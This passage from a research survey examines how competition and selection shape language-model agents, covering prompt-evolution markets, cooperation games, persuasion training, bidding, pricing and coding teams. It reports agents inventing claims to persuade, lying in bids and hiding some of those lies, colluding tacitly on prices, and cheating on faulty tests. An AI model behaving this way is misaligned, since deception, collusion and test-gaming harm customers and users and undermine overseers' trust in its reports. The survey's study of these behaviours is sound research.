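In the token market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens. At 310 tokens, about the founders' average, it loses 210 units per round, has 160 left after four rounds and goes bankrupt in the fifth. The founders therefore did about equally badly in both markets, but they lost units for inaccuracy in one and for length in the other. An agent that always submitted the number 7 would lose 400 units in almost every round of the accuracy market, but could make a steady profit in the token market if it wrote little else.

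Each market and a neutral condition ran ten times. The neutral condition had no payments, and each round the program replaced two random agents with rewritten copies of other random agents. The table gives averages over the ten runs. A founding lineage is one of the 20 original agents and its descendants.

| | Accuracy market | Token market | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
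| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Founding lineages left | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. The token market kept eliminating agents because few ever became profitable. An agent at the final average of 160 tokens still loses 60 units per round and goes bankrupt in its 17th round, whereas an agent at the accuracy market's final average of 94 percent earns 70 units per round. Over the whole experiment, the token market replaced 1.99 agents per round, compared with 0.74 in the accuracy market, so selection was probably less complete in the token market when the experiment stopped.

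The phrases that spread into late prompts in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations" and "you think out loud", while those in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word".

### Correlated traits

Agents in the token market earned as much for a wrong answer as for a right one, so selection did not directly favor lower accuracy. But Pilgrim and colleagues had switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so an agent could work out a long multiplication only in its written answer. Each intermediate step used tokens, so a prompt that forbade showing the steps saved money but left the agent to guess. Selection on cost therefore removed step-by-step reasoning and, as a result, most of the correct answers.

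Biologists call traits that change together in this way correlated traits, and they predict the change with an equation from the geneticist Russell Lande:

Δz̄ = Gβ.

Watanabe (2023), in *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures*, defines the terms. Δz̄ lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. β, the *selection gradient*, lists how strongly relative fitness depends on each trait when the other traits stay the same. G is the genetic covariance matrix, which records how much each trait varies by inheritance and how far inherited differences in one trait go along with differences in another. For token use T and accuracy A, the equation becomes

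change in T = G_TT β_T + G_TA β_A

change in A = G_TA β_T + G_AA β_A.

*Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* uses this split to separate a trait's direct response, from selection on the trait itself, from its indirect response, from selection on other traits. In the token market, β_A is zero, so the whole change in accuracy is the indirect response G_TA β_T.

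In a hypothetical population, inherited differences in token use have a standard deviation of 100 tokens (G_TT = 10,000) and a covariance of 2,400 with accuracy, measured in percentage points. If each extra token lowers relative fitness by half a percent (β_T = −0.005), token use falls by 50 tokens and accuracy by 12 percentage points in one generation, even though selection does not act directly on accuracy.

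Pilgrim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between average token use and accuracy across all 1,751 agents. The correlation was still 0.78 in the neutral condition, so the link comes from the underlying model and not from the market. The agents differ only in their prompts and pass on only their prompts, so much of this correlation should be heritable, to the extent that a rewritten prompt resembles its parent.

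Lande's equation is only a rough guide here because it holds under simplifying conditions, and in a population of 20 the matrix G changes as variants die out. Still, it shows why the side effects of a payment rule can differ between models. A model that could multiply five-digit numbers without writing anything down would have a G_TA near zero, and the same charge per token would barely affect its accuracy.

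### What the neutral condition rules out

Without selection, accuracy rose by 29 points and token use by 73 tokens, which suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 tends to make prompts longer and more careful when it rewrites them. Neither rise was statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for running 12 tests, but ten runs are too few to rule out this tendency.

The bias cannot explain the changes in the token market, where both traits moved the other way. It may explain part of the changes in the accuracy market, where final accuracy was significantly higher than without selection but final token use was not. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute three of the four changes to selection and leave open why token use rose in the accuracy market.

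Comparing the final accuracies of 94 and 67 percent probably understates the effect of selection. The accuracy market added only about 19 new agents per run, compared with 48 in the neutral condition, so rewriting had fewer chances to improve its prompts. A few rewrites were enough to raise accuracy by 29 points in the neutral condition, where 48 replacements with random parents in a population of 20 left the average final agent only about 2.4 rewrites away from a founder.

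The rewriting bias may also depend on the prompt. If a prompt already requires brevity, the model might make it stricter with each rewrite. "Silence is mandatory", another late prompt from the token market, looks like such an escalation. The neutral condition would not reveal this, because few of its prompts required silence. One could test for it by having the model rewrite the token market's final prompts for several generations, with parents chosen at random. If token use kept falling, the rewriting would account for part of what looks like selection.

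### Coherence without a price

Neither payment rule rewarded or penalized coherence, so by Lande's equation any change in it would have been indirect. In the token market, the change would equal β_T times the covariance between coherence and token use, which nobody has measured. A charge per token would make agents less coherent if they keep to a goal by writing out plans, but more coherent if short, blunt instructions make them more consistent. Competition could therefore change agents' coherence even if coherence never helped any of them win, and the direction could differ between models.

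One late prompt from the token market reads "You exist only to compute and submit". It could have spread simply because agents with this prompt wrote less, even though it sounds like an instruction to be single-minded. To see whether it also made them single-minded, researchers could test the agents in a new situation, such as a problem with a misprint that a careful assistant would point out. Pilgrim and colleagues tested only one kind of arithmetic problem, so their results do not cover the fourth sign, consistency in new situations.

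The first two signs could not appear either, because the agents neither learned from reward nor remembered earlier rounds. The third sign, the loss of costly constraints, appeared in a weak form. Careful working cost money in the token market and nearly vanished there, but not in the neutral condition. No agent dropped it for profit, so a population can lose a costly standard even when none of its members is single-minded.

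### Advice between generations

Agents that are told what they are competing for can adapt their strategies to that goal, which makes the effect of selection harder to isolate. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) instructed their agents to collect as many units as possible and told them that the best half would survive.

The 12 agents in each population start the Donor Game with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, the agents are paired, and one member of each pair can give some of its units to the other, which receives twice as many. No two agents meet twice, so a donor cannot expect its recipient to repay it. But the donor sees what share the recipient gave away in the previous round, and what the recipient's partner gave in the round before that, going back up to three rounds. Agents can use this record to favor partners that have been generous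 to others. After the game, the six richest agents stay. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then write their own strategies. Each population uses a single model and runs for ten generations.

Over five runs per model, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average. Its cooperation rose in the three runs where the first generation gave away 50 to 54 percent of its units, but not in the two that began at 44 and 47 percent. In several runs, cooperation among agents using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rose and then collapsed. OpenAI's GPT-4o became slightly less cooperative in all five runs.

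These trends could come from selection or from how each model writes new strategies. In the best Claude run, selection favored increasingly generous agents in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Over ten generations, these differences could produce both trends even if survival were random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. A neutral condition like Pilgrim and colleagues' would pass on the strategies of six random agents instead of the six richest.

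The strategies also grew more complicated. One Claude agent in the first generation opened by giving 40 percent and then copied the average of the last three donations, within limits. A strategy from the tenth generation opens at 62 percent, gives each of the three donations a different weight, has a special rule for stingy partners, adds a small random adjustment and gives more in the last 14 percent of rounds. Agents do not know how long the game lasts, so they can never apply this last rule. The unused rule does not lower their payoff, so selection does not act against it. All of these rules may serve the single goal of collecting units, but competition did not reduce the strategies to what that goal required.

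### Selection between whole models

In Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, selection acts on entire models. Two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten hand-written strategies play the prisoner's dilemma against one another. If both players cooperate, they earn 3 points each, and if both defect, they earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player nothing. The match has a fixed probability of ending after every move, and the models know this probability.

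This probability determines whether cooperating scores higher than defecting. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the match, and the match continues after each move with probability w. Always cooperating earns 3/(1 − w) points on average, and always defecting earns 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating does at least as well when w is 0.5 or more, so it scores higher when the chance of ending is 10 or 25 percent, but lower when it is 75 percent.

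The population of 24 changes over five phases. A strategy with N copies and an average score per move of F has

N′ = N · (F / F̄)²

copies in the next phase, where F̄ is the average of F over all strategies. The program rounds the results and adjusts them to restore a total of 24.

When matches had a 75 percent chance of ending after each move, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated on 2 percent of its moves and grew from 2 copies to 16. GPT-4o mini cooperated on 96 percent and was extinct by the third phase. This is a clear example of the third sign, since an agent kept cooperating when doing so put it at a disadvantage, and selection removed it. But GPT-4o mini's written reasons suggest that its cooperation was partly a mistake. In one, it noted the 75 percent chance of the match ending but still cooperated to build trust in case the match continued.

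Gemini itself adjusted its behavior to the chance of the game ending, which was stated in its prompt. The same model cooperated in 85 percent of its moves when that chance was 10 percent and in 77 percent when it was 25 percent, which fits an agent pursuing one goal under different conditions. Selection changed only the number of copies, because copies of a model had no inherited differences. Selection also favored a much simpler agent, Suspicious Tit for Tat, which took the remaining 8 of the 24 places. This is a hand-written rule with no goal, which defects first and then repeats its opponent's last move. It had also started with 2 copies.

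Cooperative models sometimes gained copies. When matches had a 10 percent chance of ending each round, GPT-4o mini grew from 2 copies to 3 while Gemini stayed at 2. In a separate tournament, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku grew from 4 copies to 5, even though it went back to cooperating 63 percent of the time after an opponent had exploited it, the highest rate of any player.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition once, so chance may explain gains of a single copy. Rounding the number of copies also hides small differences in score. Ignoring the final adjustment, a strategy with 2 copies gains a third only if it scores at least about 12 percent above the average, and loses one only if it scores at least about 13 percent below. With the newer models and a 25 percent chance of ending, no strategy gained or lost a copy in any phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this an equilibrium sweet spot, but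 score differences too small to change the rounded numbers would produce the same result.

### Attitudes as inherited traits

In some later experiments, the result expected without selection can be calculated. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four newer models for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. Each of twelve agents starts with one of these attitudes. The simulation copies agents in proportion to their scores and removes others until one attitude is left. If scores made no difference, each attitude would take over with a probability equal to its starting share.

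With four agents of each attitude, that baseline is 33 percent. Aggression took over in only 2 to 27 percent of runs, depending on the model and how the prompt described the game. Cooperation was the most common winner in 10 of 12 combinations. When aggressive agents started with 8 of the 12 places and a tenth of all moves were flipped at random, aggression won 52 to 77 percent of runs. The baseline in that case is 67 percent, so selection raised aggression's win rate by at most 10 points, and for some models lowered it.

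Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, found much stronger selection for selfishness in large groups. They simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude, either selfish or collective. Users played in groups and tended to copy the model and attitude of others who earned more. Each user's attitude also had a 0.25 percent chance of flipping in each generation. Flips were equally likely in both directions, so without selection each attitude would average 50 percent in the long run. The table shows how common the collective attitude was after about 2,000 generations, and the population's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible (0 percent) to the best (100 percent).

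| Game | Groups of 4: collective attitude | Groups of 4: payoff | Groups of 64: collective attitude | Groups of 64: payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good: the game doubles all contributions and shares them equally | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Shared risk: everyone benefits if at least half contribute | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource: heavy harvesting stops it from growing back | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

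Willis and colleagues suggest that selection between groups protects the collective attitude in small groups, because some groups of four consist entirely of cooperative agents and earn a lot. In the public-good game, contributors also lose less in small groups. A contributor gives up 1 unit and gets 2/n back in a group of n, for a net loss of 0.5 units in a group of 4 and 0.97 in a group of 64.

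This design separates selection from any bias in how new attitudes arise, but the results still depend on the models' tendencies. Selection could only choose among strategies the models had already written, and one model's "selfish" strategies cooperated more than another's. Selection made the population more selfish in large groups, but not necessarily more single-minded.

### What copies inherit

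Selection can improve a population's average without producing anything new, by removing the worst founders. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2026), in *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators*, tested for this with 12 prompts for agents that negotiate over a patent, a territory and a staffing decision. A model makes each new agent by rewriting one agent's prompt after seeing some replies from a more successful agent, the donor. The new agent should then behave partly like the donor.

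Free rewriting passed on little of the donor's behavior. When Chong and colleagues asked the rewriting model to move new agents 30 percent of the way toward the donor, the agents moved about 10 percent further than in a control that asked for no movement. The control was necessary because rewriting changes behavior by itself. New agents ended up 30 percent of the way toward the donor even when the request was zero, and they moved about as far when the rewriting model was given no donor.

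Over 40 generations of selection, free rewriting raised the population's average score from 0.66 to 0.74, but no run ended above the best founder's 0.77. Chong and colleagues conclude that selection had only removed worse founders. When the program kept the old prompt and added short rules drawn from the donor's replies, the average rose to 0.85, and all three runs beat the best founder.

Pilgrim and colleagues also used free rewriting, though with a single parent, so the same comparison would be useful for their market. About 19 new agents per run may have been enough to replace the worst of the 20 founders with copies of the best. If the final average accuracy did not exceed the best founder's, selection spread a behavior that one of the first prompts already produced. That would still count as selection in Lewontin's sense, but it would be little evidence of what many more generations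 could create.

Agents can pass on memories as well as prompts. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an agent that inherits its predecessor's whole memory also inherits what the predecessor picked up during its life, including false memories that an attacker planted. A single bad experience can therefore have a lasting effect on how a lineage behaves. In the simulated world of *TerraLingua* (2026), agents have limited lifespans, reproduce and leave behind texts that later agents can read and build on. Its populations developed cooperative norms and a division of labor. But a text can influence agents outside its author's lineage, so it is hard to tell how much selection among the agents contributed to these outcomes.

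Weights are a third thing that agents can inherit. *PopuLoRA* (2026) evolves adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a language model. It creates new adapters by altering one parent's weights or combining those of two parents. The new adapters can inherit tendencies that people could not detect by reading the agents' prompts.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tracks what happens to inherited material that selection does not act on. The models are tiny, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights, and each produces a text that serves as its genome. Running this text as a program trains a new model to produce the same text, and copying errors act as mutations.

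One lineage carried a small controller for catching falling blocks, and Hintze selected only for how well it played. The controller started at chance level and played perfectly after 107 steps of selection, while the rest of the program deteriorated. An early mutation doubled the computation needed for most copies, but it remained because selection in this lineage ignored computation. Another lineage carried 100 facts, all of which the first model could recall. Selection there rewarded copying accurately and with little computation, but not knowledge. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had changed, usually in the question. One question, for example, now contained the words "Sporo played at Wimbledon". The model still answered 84 of the 100 original questions.

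A third lineage carried a short story as useless text. The story lost its title and shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes over 300 steps. Drift may not be the only cause, because a shorter text costs less to copy and cost mattered in that lineage.

Coherence could decay in the same way if it neither affected the selection criterion nor correlated with a trait that did. The rate would depend on how faithfully agents copy whatever produces it. In Hintze's lineages most of the facts survived 300 steps, whereas in Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral market a few free rewrites changed how the average agent worked.

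## Language models trained or self-revised to beat rivals

A single language model can also adapt to competition without a population of agents to copy or remove. A developer can train the model on winning messages, or the model can rewrite its own instructions after losing or imitate a successful example. The effects of competition should show up sooner with training than with selection, because training adjusts the model directly to raise its score, while selection can act only after a useful variant appears.

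Most of the evidence concerns honesty. A model that starts lying because lies win has dropped a constraint that cost it something, which is the third sign of single-minded pursuit. But it may also have picked up a persuasive style in which exaggeration is normal, or a habit tied to one kind of task. The three explanations predict different behavior:

| What the model learned | New task where lying wins | Task where honesty wins | Costly instruction to be honest |
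|---|---|---|---|
| To pursue the score | Lies | Is honest | Ignores it |
| A persuasive style | Exaggerates if the task involves persuasion | Still exaggerates | May follow it |
| A local habit | Is mostly honest | Lies only if the task looks familiar | May follow it |

### Training on winning messages

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win customers, votes and likes. The model starts from a source text, which is an Amazon product description, a candidate's biography or a news article. Each task has 1,024 texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. Training has four steps:

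1. The model writes two messages about the same text, with some written reasoning before each.
2. GPT-4o mini plays 20 audience members with different personalities. Each one comments on both messages and picks one.
3. The message that most of them prefer goes into the training data, along with its reasoning. El and Zou discard the other message.
4. The model trains on the winners, which makes similar messages more likely in future.

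In a second version, the model also learns to predict the audience's comments. Both versions minimize

L = −log π(m | a) − λ Σ log π(t_i | a, m₁, m₂),

where π is the probability the model assigns to a text, a is the source text, m₁ and m₂ are the two messages, m is the winner with its reasoning, and t_i is the comment of audience member i. The first version sets λ to 0 and the second sets it to 1.

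During training, each draft therefore competes against another draft by the same model. In the tests, the trained model competes against its untrained version. El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content. A message counted as disinformation if it contained any number missing from the source. For instance, one post reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the article said at least 78.

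The paper's abstract reports 6.3 percent more sales with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, 4.9 percent more votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation, and 7.5 percent more engagement with 188.6 percent more disinformation. These gains and harms are on different scales, since the gains are percentage points above the 50 percent that two equal models would each win, while the harms are relative increases from low starting rates. The first two pairs also combine results from different models or training versions. The table pairs each gain with the harm from the same trained model.

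| Task and model | Training data | Wins against untrained model | Harmful messages, before → after | Relative change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Winners | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales, Llama | Winners and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Sales, Qwen | Winners | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Elections, Llama | Winners and comments | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26.2% |
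| Elections, Qwen | Winners | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Social media, Qwen | Winners and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, Llama | Winners and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | −28.9% |

The 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o checked the messages three times, and the share it judged misleading for the untrained Llama model ranged from 1.76 to 2.54 percent. That range is wider than the difference between the trained and untrained models. The rise in invented numbers in Qwen's social media posts is much better supported, because all three checks gave nearly the same rates.

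Harm and success didn't always increase together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading without selling better, and Llama's posts became more popular with fewer invented numbers. When El and Zou described the audience by age, sex, education, residence and income instead of personality, the trained models still won more often. Misleading pitches and populist language again increased, but election disinformation did not change on average.

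The models had instructions to stay faithful to the source, so the third sign appeared in several cases. But El and Zou don't report a control in which a model trains on randomly chosen drafts. Training on its own writing might change a model's honesty whichever drafts the audience chose. The first two signs could not appear, because the models had no separate rewards that could narrow and each contest ended after one message.

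The gains carried over to human participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 percent). The significance test treats these choices as independent, although they concern only 49 pairs of pitches.

### The pressure to persuade

A model can learn to fabricate even when it has no rival. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecutor receives a fixed list of evidence and has three turns to persuade a juror, played by another language model. Its reward is the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

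When a juror initially put the probability of guilt at 10 percent, the two untrained models, acting as prosecutors, raised it by 37 and 49 points. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, and they went from about one invented claim per trial to more than six. Rewarding persuasion was enough to produce the lies, since no other prosecutor was competing for the juror. Competition may still give developers a reason to train models this way.

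The trained models also invented more claims when they played a house seller or a nutrition adviser, which suggests that the habit isn't limited to trials. But all three tasks involve persuasion, so the models could be carrying over a persuasive style just as easily as pursuit of the score.

Wei and colleagues also showed the models claims that the models had invented and asked whether each one was true. As training progressed, the models became worse at spotting the same false claims, so some fabrication may be confusion rather than deliberate deception. But when extra training made the models almost perfect at spotting fabrications, they still used misaligned tactics about as often as before.

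Bargaining offers a clearer case of dishonesty that doesn't benefit the dishonest agent. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models haggle over groceries. Each side had a price limit, and in some trials only one side knew both limits. The better-informed side often misled the other but got a worse deal. When two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 both knew both limits, the seller got 48 percent of the gains from trade. When only the seller knew both, its share fell to 29 percent, mainly because uninformed buyers opened with tougher offers. The models had not been trained for this game, and their dishonesty looks more like an imitation of how people haggle than an effective pursuit of profit.

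Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with its own profit as the only reward. It became better at bargaining and less honest. When they trained a buyer and a seller together, the pair settled into aggressive bargaining that favored the seller and produced less total gain than before training. In this game, total gain falls only when a deal fails, so the trained agents must have missed more deals that would have benefited both of them.

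### Bidders that rewrite their strategies

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) left the models' weights unchanged and let the agents revise their written strategies. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a client's contract. In one, the client wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder has a minimum price of $3,500 but needs 21 days. The other needs 10 days but has a minimum price of $6,500, so neither can truthfully promise to meet both the budget and the deadline. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders write and can't check it. Another copy of GPT-4o is given the bidders' true abilities and counts their false claims.

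After a five-round session, the agent reviews the session and rewrites its strategy once. Ying and colleagues tested this with six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2. The table gives averages across the six models before and after the rewrite.

| | Instructions don't mention deception | Instructions permit deception |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions won | 6% → 37% | 7% → 41% |
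| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% → 94% | 94% → 95% |
| Turns with a false claim | 48% → 63% | 67% → 76% |

The agents lied in most sessions before they revised anything, so deception didn't emerge from competition here. The revision made them lie more often, but the larger change was that they won much more often afterward. The win rates before the revision match those from a separate test with one-message bids, where the two bidders' win rates add up to at most 16 percent, so the client usually chose neither.

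Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which in biology means one that rivals cannot displace once it is common. One rewrite by one bidder can't show that deception meets this definition.

They then guided the rewriting in ten scenarios with three of the models, with deception permitted throughout. For neutral guidance, they only had the agent reflect on how to do better. For deception guidance, they encouraged it to win at all costs. For honesty guidance, they told it not to lie because getting caught would ruin its reputation, although the client had no way to catch it.

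Gemini won every session under honesty guidance, but the guidance didn't make the agents honest. With it, Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 under neutral guidance, and they made them in fewer turns. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as greater rhetorical effort, but they define the measure as a count of false claims. Agents made false claims under both kinds of guidance, so the experiment doesn't compare honest bidders with dishonest ones.

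The transfer result needs the same caution. Agents developed a strategy in one scenario and used it in nine new ones. Without any revision, they won 11 to 22 percent of the new contests. With deception-guided strategies, Gemini and Qwen won all of them, while Qwen won 67 percent with an honesty-guided strategy. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception generalizes better because it doesn't depend on the scenario.

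Dishonest bids have an advantage because an agent can promise any client to meet the budget and the deadline without knowing anything about the trade, whereas an honest bidder has to find a real strength that suits the client. The advantage would probably shrink if clients could check claims or refuse to rehire agents that had lied.

What the agents learned transferred across trades, so it probably wasn't specific to online shops. But the narrow rule "promise whatever the client asks for" works in all ten scenarios, so an agent could succeed with it without pursuing winning in general. The agents did seem to be aware that they were deceiving. After neutral guidance, they acknowledged every deception the auditor had found. After deception guidance, Gemini and Qwen acknowledged only about 70 percent and described some of the rest as legitimate tactics.

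### Prompts that keep prices high

Optimizing for profit can also make agents cooperate at their customers' expense. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), two GPT-5.2 agents sold competing products for 30 periods. They could see each other's past prices but couldn't exchange messages. Both used the same strategic prompt. Another language model used records from four markets to revise this prompt three times, aiming to raise the agents' combined profit.

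The agents already priced above the competitive level without any extra prompt. The revisions didn't significantly change total profit, but they made prices more stable and brought each agent's profit closer to what it would earn if one company owned both products (p = 0.03). This evidence is modest because Tian compared two measures over several rounds. The behavior carried over to four new markets with different demand.

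The agents coordinated through instructions in their revised prompts to keep a steady discount relative to the competitor, avoid identical prices and raise prices when the competitor does, although none of the prompts included an instruction to collude.

Tian's optimizer worked for both sellers at once, so the agents weren't learning to beat each other, and neither seller's prompt could spread by undercutting the other. Its criterion also favored cooperation. By contrast, agents in simulated vending businesses, where each is judged on its own earnings, have broken price agreements.

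*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) connects price coordination to the second sign, longer horizons. In the paper's model, two sellers keep prices high until one undercuts the other, and then both charge the competitive price forever. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation lasts only if both sellers value later profits enough.

Keppo and colleagues tested the prediction on agents running the open model DeepSeek-R1, using prompts to set how far ahead each agent should look when maximizing profit. Two patient agents charged 22 percent above the competitive price, a mixed pair charged 10 percent above it, and two shortsighted agents charged about the competitive price. With five patient sellers, the markup was only 3 percent.

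The agents adjusted to the time horizon in their instructions, as an agent with a coherent goal should. But the experimenters, not a selection process, set that horizon. Selection on joint profit would probably favor patient prompts, while selection on each seller's own profit might not, because a shortsighted seller can gain by undercutting a patient one.

### Cheating by example

An agent can also pick up a winning trick from another agent's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Before each experiment, Vaid registered the design, sample size, main outcome, analysis code and a predicted range for the result, which makes it hard to choose a favorable analysis afterwards.

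Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade special code to get around tests and told the agent to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if its code passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, they could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. After seeing a cheat that the system had accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

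Some of this cheating seems aimed at a higher score. Of 68 agents working alone with an empty record, 30 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 team agents who were not told this, 4 cheated. But many agents also copied cheats that had brought no reward. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, the share of agents copying the cheat fell from 96 percent to 68 percent, but it should have fallen further if they cared only about their scores.

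Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows agents that cheating is allowed and also gives them a method that works. The second effect would explain why agents also copied rejected cheats.

The transfer tests suggest that the habit of cheating depends on what the agent can currently see. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

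Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the unlabeled work of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the cheating that had spread widely on the first left no lasting tendency to cheat.

These agents were teammates, not competitors, and the experiments did not copy or remove any of them. The cheat spread among them without changing their weights. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), agents that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning passed the strategy on through shared code, memory and written plans. The system could then send more tasks to the agents that cheated, because their work appeared to succeed, and this step resembles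 selection. Code review reduced the number of cheats in the final output.

### When honesty pays

A model that lies only to raise its score should stop when lying lowers it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested this with language models acting as merchants and writing product listings. Under competitive pressure, 63 to 80 percent of the product features they added were false, despite instructions to be honest. The merchants saw their reputation as a star rating, and in some conditions false claims led to complaints, a lower rating and fewer sales.

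This penalty alone barely changed the merchants' behavior. Adding a general note to reflect after each drop in their rating made no difference either. They made fewer false claims only when they instead received a note with instructions to watch their reputation and sales and reconsider what might have hurt them. The note didn't mention honesty. With a memory that kept the lesson active, the share of added features that were false fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that had lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

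Yang and colleagues' own controls make their conclusion that the merchants were honest out of self-interest less certain. A merchant that consistently pursued sales should have responded to the penalty without a reminder, but without one, these merchants mostly kept making false claims, as if they were writing sales copy rather than trying to protect their income. When the same kind of note appeared every round, merchants also became more honest in markets where lying carried no penalty, so the wording of the note accounts for at least part of the effect.

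During training, Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the prosecutor's reward for each type of misaligned tactic it used. Because the juror's probability can rise only from 0.1 to 1, few tactics could add more reward than the penalty removed. After 200 steps, the models used slightly less than half as many of these tactics as the untrained models. They still became more persuasive, but by much less than without the penalty. Coercive tactics declined more than false claims. The models clearly responded to the reward, but their remaining false claims were lowering it, which suggests habit or confusion.

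Explicit instructions had weaker and less lasting effects. When Wei and colleagues gave the models a full list of acceptable and unacceptable tactics, misaligned tactics fell by 6 and 14 percent before training, but the benefit faded as training rewarded only persuasion. Some models wrote in their reasoning that a tactic was forbidden and then used it. This is the best evidence in these studies that training for a score can lead a model to break a rule it can still state.

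Warnings from teammates worked better in Vaid's teams, as long as they came early. When the record didn't say whether the cheat had been accepted, a warning about the faulty test reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82 percent cheated despite a warning. Keppo and colleagues found that pricing agents running GPT-5-mini also responded to instructions to avoid collusion.

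No study put the same trained model through all three tests. Wei and colleagues came closest, but they rewarded honesty only by retraining the model. A more direct test would take a prosecutor trained to persuade by any means and tell it, without further training, that the juror now checks every claim and acquits after the first false one. If it was pursuing convictions, it would immediately limit itself to claims the evidence supports.

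## Simulated businesses and economies of language-model agents

The prosecutors, bidders and merchants in the previous section each had one narrow job, so they could succeed with a persuasive style or a single trick. An agent that runs a whole business has to buy stock, set prices, answer complaints and deal with rivals for months, which gives it many more chances to break a rule or lose track of its goal. Most of these contests don't copy the winners or remove the losers, so they can show which behaviors succeed among existing models but not which behaviors selection would produce.

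### A year with a vending machine

The best-known contest comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents. *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo version, in which a language model starts with $500 and manages one simulated vending machine for a simulated year. The model searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine, and keeps notes and reminders. Sales depend on price, season, weather and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and an agent that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row is eliminated. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the terms after a deal, others go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

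The system prompt makes profit the agent's primary goal and states that the agent will be "judged solely on" its bank balance at the end of the year, so an agent that plans in March for December is following its instructions. The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' market never learned what the market paid for, but these agents know the criterion from the first message. They do not learn from reward during the year and have no discount factor, so the first two signs of single-minded pursuit cannot appear.

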